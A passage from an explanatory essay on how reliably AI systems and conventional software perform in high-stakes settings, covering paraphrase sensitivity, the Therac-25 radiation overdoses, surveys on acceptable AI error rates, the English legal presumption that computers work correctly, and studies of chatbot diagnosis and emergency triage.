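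Repeatability is still useful. After an accident, an investigator can rerun the recorded prompt, confirm that the model produced the harmful answer, and then change one detail at a time to find what triggered it. Xin and colleagues point out that anyone with the same setup can check a recorded output bit for bit, which would expose an altered log. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a major Chinese model, describes deterministic routines as helpful for debugging. They also help with regression testing, in which engineers rerun old test cases after an update to see whether anything has changed. If server load can alter 790 of 1,319 texts, a changed text is poor evidence that the update had any effect.

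However, Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical outputs only for the same model, hardware, software and division of work among processors. To reproduce the output, an investigator would therefore need the whole system as it was on the day of the accident, and the hospital's supplier may have updated it since.

### The same question in other words

Determinism guarantees the same output only for the same input, and two nurses with the same question will rarely type the same words. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much wording affects a model's output. They used a language model to paraphrase questions from four standard tests and filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs, and agreement that both versions had exactly the same meaning was 92 to 98 per cent, depending on the test. The team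 then tested 13 models on the questions, using deterministic decoding.

Rewording usually changed a model's accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but the changes on individual questions were much larger. The table shows this for GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study. The last column gives the share of questions on which the verdict for the original wording (right, wrong or, on the two factual tests, not attempted) differed from the most common verdict across the rewordings.

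| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Change in accuracy (points) | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3% | +0.1 | 13.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | −1.2 | 9.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | −0.4 | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 94.4% | −3.5 | 4.9% |

On SimpleQA, the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The most extreme case was a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, whose accuracy on TruthfulQA did not change although its verdict changed on 23 per cent of the questions. Larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning first were steadier, but their verdicts still changed on some questions.

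GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and there is less evidence on newer models. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. When its researchers reworded the instructions in three ways and repeated the labelling on 1,000 tasks, 84 to 89 per cent of the labels stayed the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, found no reliable change in the overall choices of four models across 262 reworded prompts. This is reassuring about averages, but averages were also fairly stable in the study by Faghih and colleagues.

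Faghih and colleagues also tried to improve answers by having each model paraphrase a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers, which the team counts as an improvement. But all six also gave more wrong answers, and in five of them wrong answers increased much more than correct ones. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, went from 9 to 12 per cent correct and from 40 to 68 per cent wrong, because it abstained less often. The exception, GPT-4o, gave fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones, which seems preferable for drug doses.

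### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose software used no learned model or random sampling. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, installed eleven in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died as a result. There was never an official investigation, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

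The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays produced from that beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if something was wrong. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which one programmer had written over several years with very little documentation.

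AECL's 1983 safety analysis covered malfunctions but left out programming errors. AECL assumed that testing had reduced these errors, that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or random disturbances such as stray alpha particles. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

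In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to treat a man's upper back with 180 rads of electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, went back up the screen to change it to "e", and returned to the bottom within eight seconds. The screen showed "beam ready". When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him again. He died five months after the accident. Simulations later suggested that he may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

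AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the message, and one of them reportedly said an overdose was impossible. The hospital resumed using the machine on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the message, and they found that it depended on how fast she typed. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type quickly.

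The fault occurred during the eight seconds the program took to set the machine's magnets. Leveson and Turner explain that the program checked for changes to the prescription only while a flag was on, and it switched the flag off after setting the first magnet instead of the last. If the operator edited the prescription after that, the change reached the screen and the turntable but not the beam settings. The turntable was therefore positioned for electrons while the beam still had its X-ray settings. AECL corrected this by moving the instruction that switched off the flag, and added a check that the operator had finished editing.

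The Therac-25's behavior depended on the operator's typing speed, a hidden input like the number of other users on a language model's server. AECL's engineers typed too slowly to reproduce the malfunction, though they thought they were repeating what the operator had done.

A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, one routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which cannot exceed 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at that moment, with the turntable still in the position for aligning the patient under a light. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April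 from complications of the overdose. The arithmetic was the same every time, although a fault that appears on one pass in 256 looks random to an operator. AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

Confidence in the machine made the faults harder to find. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch, modified the machine and announced that it was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima developed unexplained burns that December, the hospital's staff relied on this figure and did not suspect the machine. The British Post Office later similarly trusted its faulty accounting system, Horizon, when it prosecuted the people who ran its branches.

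The Therac-20 had the same editing fault as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, where students learned on a Therac-20, fuses blew whenever a new class began to edit prescriptions in unusual ways. The interlocks kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance.

### Tracing a fault

A conventional program and a language model can both give dangerous output while running exactly as built, but a conventional program is usually easier to correct. For the Therac-25, one rule might be that the beam must stay off unless the turntable matches the type of treatment. An engineer can find the instruction that breaks this rule and change it on all eleven machines. Even before the correction was ready, AECL could help hospitals avoid the trigger by asking them to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and disable the switch beneath it with tape, so that nobody could go back and edit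 a prescription.

The chatbots' answer of 270 mg of lidocaine cannot be traced to an instruction that an engineer could change. On a deterministic server, an engineer could reproduce the answer and check every multiplication and addition behind it, and all of them would be correct to within rounding. The wrong dose comes from the combined effect of a very large number of learned values, and an engineer usually cannot identify any single value as the mistake. Developers can train the model further on the right answer, but only tests will show whether it now answers correctly when someone rewords the question, and whether the training has made other answers worse. Developers also cannot give hospitals a list of the wordings to avoid.

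A general chatbot also lacks a written specification that gives the right response to every prompt. For a narrow task, such as stating the maximum doses of 40 drugs, pharmacists could write one, and an ordinary program could then check the model's answers against it.

Ordinary software does not always have these advantages. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration noted that the Therac-25's software appeared to lack specifications and a test plan. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as failing to anticipate a situation, and a program can follow such requirements perfectly and still be dangerous. They also warn against relying on fixes to individual faults, because "there will always be another bug". For example, moving the flag instruction would not have fixed the counter in Yakima.

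After the accidents, AECL hired an outside consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found no faulty path through the functions that controlled beam energy and scanning, but the code was too complex for the inspection to provide much confidence in them. AECL therefore added interlocks for both functions that were independent of the computer. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* (2017) that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

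## What do people and courts expect of machines?

The hospital staff in Yakima expected the Therac-25 to be safe, so they did not suspect it. "Expect" here means "predict", but people also use the word for a demand, as when a hospital expects its nurses to wash their hands. Many people predict that an AI will make mistakes and still demand that it make fewer than a trained professional. Criminal courts in England and Wales, by contrast, assume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not.

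### How accurate must a medical AI be?

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed a questionnaire about acceptable AI error rates to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults from the general population in Sweden in 2025. It described three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and detecting heart attacks from an electrocardiogram (ECG). For each task, respondents read how well people perform it now and then gave the largest number of cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

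In the chest pain case, a nurse referred 84 of 100 patients with true emergencies and 66 of 100 patients who did not need referral. The table gives her results and the two groups' demands as sensitivity (the share of true emergencies detected) and specificity (the share of harmless cases left alone).

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 84% | 34% |
| AI, as physicians required | 95% | 50% |
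| AI, as the public required | 100% | 50% |

The other two tasks produced a similar pattern. The public's 100 per cent is presumably a median, because *AI must outperform physicians*, the University of Gothenburg's press release on the survey, reports only that many members of the public wanted no missed cases.

Any system can raise its sensitivity by referring more people. As Rasmus Arvidsson put it in the release, "just make it say that everyone is sick!" A standard model from signal detection theory gives a rough idea of what extra caution would cost. Suppose the nurse gives each patient a risk score and refers everyone above a cut-off, and that the scores of emergencies and of harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is

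d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The nurse's d′ is 0.99 − 0.41, or 0.58. If she lowered her cut-off until she caught 95 of 100 emergencies, she would also refer 86 of 100 harmless cases. The physicians' demand corresponds to a d′ of 1.64, so they were asking for a system that separates the two groups nearly three times as well as she does, which no change of cut-off can provide. Even that system, if its operators set it to catch 99 emergencies in 100, would refer 75 of 100 harmless cases. The public's demand, taken literally, is impossible in this model. Bell curves have no end, so a system that never misses anyone has to refer everyone.

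Only about 225 physicians (45 per cent) and 155 members of the public (31 per cent) replied, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. But the samples were random and the respondents knew how well the nurse performed, so this is better evidence than most surveys of attitudes to AI.

Specialists expect more of an AI in some jobs than in others. For *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees, 16 per cent of those invited. For an AI that helps dermatologists to diagnose, 52 per cent wanted it to match or beat the best dermatologist. For an AI that helps non-specialists to screen for melanoma, only 38 per cent did, and most of the others would accept the level of an average dermatologist or slightly better. The lower standard makes sense, because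 an average dermatologist already does better than a non-specialist working alone.

A radiology department in Copenhagen began using an AI to look for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, and it misclassified its first patient. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team was surprised at its own scepticism afterwards. At a morning conference in February 2022, the team asked staff, from radiologists to secretaries, how often people may make mistakes on this task and then how often an AI may. The 44 staff who answered gave averages of 11.3 per cent for people and 6.8 per cent for AI. Earlier tests had put the actual error rates at 10 to 14 per cent for people and 13 per cent for this AI. The staff's limit for people was therefore close to the actual rate, but their limit for AI was about half the actual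 rate of either.

This result is fragile. The team excluded a 45th member of staff, who would have accepted an error rate of 30 per cent from people and 80 per cent from AI. Including that answer would make the averages 11.7 per cent for people and 8.4 per cent for AI, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference would no longer be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07). Everyone also answered the question about people first. In addition, a wrong reading of an arthritic knee does not endanger anyone's life.

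### How safe must a self-driving car be?

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people, asking some whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving cars and others whether they would accept them from human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for the same share of people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than in today's traffic.

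People may demand so much of self-driving cars partly because they believe they drive better than average, according to Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), who ran three studies with 4,566 participants. A driver who really is twice as safe as the average would be right to refuse a car that is only one and a half times as safe. Many of the people who reason this way must be wrong about their own driving, but the average human is still not the obvious baseline for everyone. A patient with access to an excellent cardiologist could make the same objection to a triage program that merely beats the average nurse.

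### The perfect automation schema and algorithm aversion

In experiments by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), nearly 275 students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with advice from an automated aid or from another person. The students favoured the automated aid in questionnaires, but during the task they were more likely to disregard its advice than a person's. The researchers explained this by a "perfect automation schema", a belief that machines work perfectly. On their account, people expect other people to make mistakes, so a colleague's error reduces trust only a little, while a machine's error contradicts the belief and reduces trust sharply.

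A small calculation shows how one mistake can have such different effects. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that a device is perfect and a 5 per cent chance that it is broken and wrong half the time. She predicts an error rate of 2.5 per cent. After one error she knows the device is broken, and her prediction rises to 50 per cent. Now suppose she thinks a colleague is equally likely to be someone who errs 10 per cent of the time or someone who errs 20 per cent of the time. One error raises her prediction from 15 to 16.7 per cent. Her reasoning is correct in both cases, but she started by assuming that the device could err only if it was broken. A language model sometimes errs when nothing is broken, so the doctor who calls a wrong lidocaine dose a malfunction is making the same assumption.

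In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human, for example about how well business students would do. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and the correct answers were less likely to bet on the model, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake, a pattern called algorithm aversion.

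Later experiments complicate both findings. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Three experiments with about 820 participants, on loan decisions, X-rays and a simulated chemical plant, found no sign of a perfect automation schema. Each participant received recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert, and half of them saw one obvious mistake. In the X-ray and chemical plant tasks, the mistake lowered trust, but no more for machines than for people. Participants trusted the human more, with an average score of 83 in the X-ray task, compared with 66 for the AI.

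The human adviser in these experiments was an expert, whereas earlier studies had used advisers without special knowledge. This difference probably matters a great deal, because people may rate a machine above a fellow student but below a radiologist. Patients deciding whether to trust a medical AI will usually compare it with a doctor. The perfect automation schema therefore seems a poor general account of how people see AI today. Participants also underestimated the reliability of every kind of adviser. In the X-ray task, their average estimate was 77 per cent, when the true figure was 90 or 100 per cent.

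The preference reversed when participants imagined being judged themselves. For a decision on their own loan, they preferred either technical system to a human, perhaps because they hoped for less personal bias. For their own X-ray, they preferred only the conventional system to a human.

Someone who doubts the accuracy figures for an AI might well accept it only if it outperformed the nurse by a large margin. The Swedish respondents, whose trust in AI was only moderate, may have reasoned this way. What people say about machines is also a poor predictor of how they act. Some who demand near-perfection in a questionnaire will follow a machine's wrong advice at work, a tendency called automation bias.

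### Has experience with chatbots changed expectations?

Anyone who uses a chatbot regularly will catch it making mistakes, which could teach people to expect errors even from machines that are working properly. Arvidsson and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of British general practitioners who used generative AI rose from 20 per cent in 2024 to 25 per cent in 2025. They also cite survey data showing that 17 per cent of Americans used it for health questions at least monthly. In their own survey, just over seven in ten Swedish physicians had tried chat-based tools, though few used them for clinical decisions. About one in ten members of the public had used AI for health advice.

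Experience with chatbots does not seem to have made the physicians lenient, since they still required 95 per cent sensitivity. They accepted some errors where many members of the public accepted none, but that may be because doctors know more about missed diagnoses. They trusted chat-based tools about as much as they trusted the AI-based systems that now often interpret ECGs.

Scheetz and colleagues asked Australian dermatologists a similar question in 2019, when 14 per cent had ever used AI and 63 per cent wanted diagnostic AI to be at least as good as the best dermatologist. By 2024, 43 per cent had used AI for clinical purposes and the share wanting this standard had fallen to 52 per cent. With only 97 respondents in the earlier survey and 122 in the later one, a drop of that size could easily be chance. Eight people also skipped the question in 2024, and without them the share is 56 per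 cent. To find out whether using chatbots changes the error rate people will accept, researchers would need to ask the same people before and after they start using them.

### How English law came to trust computers

Older English common law presumed that mechanical instruments were working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that Parliament reversed this for computers with section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Anyone who wanted to use a computer record as evidence had to show that "at all material times the computer was operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the record. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the record inaccurate.

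In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on dropping this requirement. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, strongly supported the change in its reply, as Computer Weekly revealed in 2021 after a freedom of information request by the computer scientist Steven Murdoch. In 1997 the Commission recommended repealing section 69, and Parliament did so in 1999. From 2000 the courts again presumed that a computer had worked correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

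A defendant only has to show that the software may not have been working correctly, and the other side must then prove that it was. In practice, she needs access to the system or to records of its faults to show this, and the organisation accusing her usually controls both.

When Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters using figures that software faults had made false. Like the Therac-25, Horizon used no learned model, but a sub-postmaster was in a far worse position to find its faults than AECL's engineers had been in Tyler.

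Lawyers disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the wrongful convictions. DIGIT reported the government's view that the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption would protect a court from a party that misleads it. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* also argues that bringing back section 69 would not solve the problems exposed by the Post Office cases. They have a point, because a prosecutor who hides known faults could also produce a witness to say that the system worked. An honest witness could be wrong too, as AECL's engineers were after the first accident in Tyler. But section 69 would at least have required the Post Office to present evidence about Horizon in every case, and a defence lawyer could have questioned it. The presumption let the Post Office avoid presenting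 that evidence unless a defendant with no access to the system found something wrong with it.

### The attempt at reform

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It proposed limiting any reform to software-generated evidence, including AI output, and excluding material that a device merely captures or records. The reform would cover Horizon's accounts but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, responded that the prosecution should bear the burden of proof and that probabilistic AI should have its own tier of scrutiny.

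On 11 February 2026, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have reinstated section 69. In her speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that a lone defendant cannot "look in the black box". Ministers had objected to earlier proposals, saying that almost all criminal cases rely to some extent on computer evidence, so a change could cause long delays. Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer, replied that evidence so many cases depend on should not escape scrutiny.

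Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment and returned on 10 March with a more flexible one. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was "reasonably satisfied of the reliability of the evidence". James Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the minister on the law abroad. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, the letter said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Arbuthnot said criminal justice in such countries had not come to a halt. Kidron warned that in an age of AI hallucinations and deepfakes, the presumption that computers are reliable was untrue and would create distrust in the law.

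Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, because the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* record that the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The rules were meant to promote compliance with existing law on business records and on machine output that depends on information from a person. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case involving computer output, that the computer worked correctly.

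The draft was left out of the next set of rules, the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which were made in June and have mostly been in force since 5 October. They change neither the part on hearsay nor the presumption. It is also doubtful whether procedural rules could abolish the presumption, which is part of the common law. At its June meeting, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is also a matter for the common law. The Post Office has opposed the first appeal against a conviction based on Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that the Capture convictions are unsafe.

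Both the presumption and section 69 concern whether the computer was working properly, which is the wrong test for a generative model. Suppose a hospital is on trial over a patient's death, and the evidence includes a language model's summary of the medical notes that falsely states the patient had no allergies. An engineer could truthfully testify that the servers were running, nobody had tampered with them and every calculation was correct. That testimony would satisfy much of section 69 without helping the court determine whether the patient had allergies. Chakrabarti's second amendment suits such evidence better because it concerns the reliability of the evidence rather than the condition of the machine. A court could then ask how often the model's summaries omit or invent facts, and whether anyone had checked this one against the notes.

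### Is a stricter standard for machines a mistake?

The simplest objection to a stricter standard for machines is that a missed heart attack is equally bad whoever misses it. If an AI catches 90 of every hundred emergencies and the nurse catches 84, with no more unnecessary referrals, refusing the AI because it falls short of 95 means missing six more patients. A system that is no better than people can also be worth having. Arvidsson and colleagues mention that modest accuracy can still ease workloads and expand access to care, and Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether a slightly less accurate machine might be acceptable in a department short of radiologists. For a patient who would otherwise see nobody, the AI should be compared with no assessment at all rather than with the nurse.

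Scale partly supports a stricter standard, though less than people often suppose. If a model replaces a thousand nurses and misses the same share of emergencies, the expected number of missed patients stays the same, but the misses are distributed differently. A nurse's blind spot affects her own patients, while a model's affects everyone with that presentation in every hospital that uses it. Second opinions also lose their value. If two nurses each miss 16 per cent of emergencies and their errors are independent, both will miss 2.6 per cent of emergencies. Two copies of one model, run on the same information, may miss the same 16 per cent. Real nurses share some blind spots, so the real difference is smaller, but it is still a good reason to demand more of a model that will be used everywhere than of one used in a single clinic. One advantage of a shared model is that a correction can reach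 every hospital at once.

Accountability matters to people at least as much as accuracy does. When Ploug and colleagues (2021) asked the Danish public what mattered most about AI in health care, the top answer was that physicians remain ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment. Having the AI's decisions explained came next. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies, including one in which Australian women broadly accepted AI in breast screening provided it performed well and humans stayed involved. In the experiments with loans, X-rays and the chemical plant, participants also held the human adviser far more responsible than the AI. A lower error rate does not make anyone answerable for the errors that remain. If people set a strict limit because they fear that nobody will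 take the blame, the law could address that fear more directly by deciding in advance whether the hospital or the developer is liable.

The best reason for holding machines to a stricter standard is that they make unfamiliar kinds of error. Hospitals know from long experience how tired or inexperienced nurses go wrong, and they have arranged shifts, training and supervision accordingly. Those precautions don't guard against a model failing on a case that any nurse would find easy, as a "reasoning" model did with the altered riddle about the surgeon. Lenskjold and colleagues leave open whether people should tolerate an AI that errs as often as humans but on different patients. If the machine misdiagnoses patients whom staff would have diagnosed correctly, staff may catch some of the errors, provided they see its output in time. If the machine acts alone, those patients lose a correct diagnosis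 they would otherwise have had, although others gain one.

Unfamiliarity also makes distribution shift more dangerous, because hospital staff cannot easily predict which of their patients the model will handle worse than it handled those in tests. Requiring the model to outperform humans by some margin is a sensible precaution against that. The margin should depend on how closely the test patients resembled the hospital's own, and it should shrink as evidence from actual use accumulates. None of these arguments justifies demanding zero missed emergencies, because the nurse does not meet that standard and it would keep out systems that could save some of the 16 patients she misses.

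## How often do current models err when lives are at stake?

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. The system runs a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5, as a panel of simulated doctors who challenge each other's conclusions before they settle on a diagnosis. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes the results from the paper's abstract:

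| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The system did far better than the physicians on both sets, but it got about one diagnosis in six wrong on the hard cases and one in five on the more typical ones.

### What the simulated cases leave out

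Medical AI usually receives a patient's symptoms, test results and scans all at once. MAI-DxO has to gather this information step by step, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It decides what to ask about the patient's history, which tests to order and, after seeing the results, whether to order more. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit. This makes the test more realistic, which matters for safety because a system that asks questions may discover facts it wasn't given. The chatbots in the insulin study gave dangerous advice because the parent had not mentioned an earlier injection.

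The human baseline is weaker than it looks. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, although teams of specialists would normally handle cases as hard as those in the journal. The physicians could use textbooks and the internet, which raised their score by 14 points from 22 per cent. Consulting a specialist might have raised it more. The emergency cases make a fairer comparison, because generalists do see such patients.

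A simulation also can't show whether anyone would have received better treatment or lived longer. All the emergency patients in the test had been admitted to hospital, so the test provides little evidence of how the system would handle the many who should go home. And real patients may forget or deny the injection, unlike simulated ones, which answer from a written record.

Much of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt got 78.9 per cent of the hard cases right, only about four points less than with MAI-DxO. The newer GPT-5.5 got 72 per cent alone and nearly 87 per cent with MAI-DxO. On the emergency cases it scored about 85 per cent with or without MAI-DxO. A hospital that upgraded from GPT-5 alone to GPT-5.5 alone would therefore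 have gone from 21 errors per hundred hard cases to 28.

Progress on the hard cases has been slow since June 2025, when Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported that an earlier version of the system scored 85.5 per cent with OpenAI's o3. Microsoft's researchers say that gains shrink as models approach the theoretical maximum. That may be right, since some of the records may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, but it doesn't make a wrong diagnosis any less harmful to the patient.

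Other studies have used real patients. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a paper, also in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1, by now an old model, outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases. Google had its conversational system AMIE interview patients before their urgent-care appointments, while a person monitored each conversation for safety. ReachMD reports that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 per cent of cases, and that its top three did in 75 per cent. Blinded assessors rated AMIE's lists and the safety of its treatment plans about the same as the primary care providers', but the providers' plans were more practical and cost less.

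So the large advantage over doctors disappeared in the clinic, although AMIE is a different system and urgent-care patients are mostly easier to diagnose than cases chosen for a medical journal. The 90 per cent may also be slightly too high, because patients could discuss AMIE's suggestions with the provider, whose final diagnosis served as the right answer. Microsoft plans its own hospital study in Boston, in which patients will receive their usual care and those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO.

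### Sorting emergencies

Diagnosis usually happens with a doctor in the room, but people increasingly use chatbots at home for triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 patient scenarios, from minor complaints to emergencies, to test ChatGPT Health's triage advice (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Three physicians used the guidelines of 56 medical societies to set the correct level of urgency for each scenario. The team ran every scenario under 16 conditions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether somebody played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 conversations. ChatGPT Health rated 52 per cent of the emergencies as less urgent than they were.

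ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. It gave the same advice to patients whose breathing was about to fail. It also sent roughly 65 per cent of non-urgent cases to a doctor, DHInsights (2026) reports. Urgent and non-urgent patients alike were told something like "see a doctor soon", so changing the cut-off would not fix both errors.

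The 52 per cent error rate is less reliable than it seems, because 16 versions of one scenario are not 16 different emergencies. If the team counted every conversation, the unrounded figure of 51.6 per cent would fit 33 errors in 64 conversations, which is only four scenarios. The next smallest total that fits is 128 conversations, with 66 errors across eight scenarios. With four scenarios, replacing one could change the error rate by up to 25 percentage points.

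The error rate also depends on how the question is asked. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 scenarios through six leading models in four formats, with clinicians checking the versions rewritten in a patient's natural language. The rate varied across models, and much of it depended on the required form of the answer and on how a grader converted a paragraph of advice into one of four levels. They acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. Their result is a good reason not to quote 52 per cent as the error rate of chatbots in general. It does less to excuse telling the patient with failing lungs to wait a day, which is wrong however the answer is scored.

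*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared newer models on respiratory questions and found lower error rates. Each model gave 150 responses, 50 of them to high-risk cases. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk cases under-triaged | 8% | 16% | 22% |
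| High-risk cases severely under-triaged | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Other cases under-triaged | 3% | 6% | 9% |

ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four high-risk cases out of 50. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 per cent, so it is unclear whether the best model here meets the limit of 5 missed emergencies in 100 that the Swedish physicians set for chest pain.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a study of about 1,500 children, provides a human baseline for triage. The nurses chose the same level of urgency as the physicians for 53.1 per cent of patients.

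ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians' urgency ratings for 76.1 per cent of the children, and Grok 3 for 47.0 per cent. Both models are now old. These figures count ratings that were too urgent as errors, along with those that were not urgent enough, and agreement with a physician doesn't guarantee that a rating is correct. Experienced staff also often disagree with each other about urgency.

### Why average accuracy misleads

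Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people who describe their symptoms to a chatbot have an emergency. A chatbot that told all 1,000 to stay at home would be right 98 per cent of the time but would miss every emergency.

The respiratory study shows a milder version of this. Grok 4.1's advice was acceptable in 75.3 per cent of all cases, but in only 62 per cent of high-risk cases, compared with 82 per cent of the others. A third of the test cases were high-risk, a far larger share than in normal chatbot use. If only 20 in 1,000 were high-risk, the same model would average 81.6 per cent, about six points higher, even though its advice in high-risk cases would be no better.

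An average score can also hide where in the diagnostic process a model errs. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who scored models separately on several parts of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors use that list early on to decide which dangerous conditions to rule out first. A model that omits a condition may still reach the right diagnosis from the test results, but only if someone ordered the relevant test.

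### Errors over many steps

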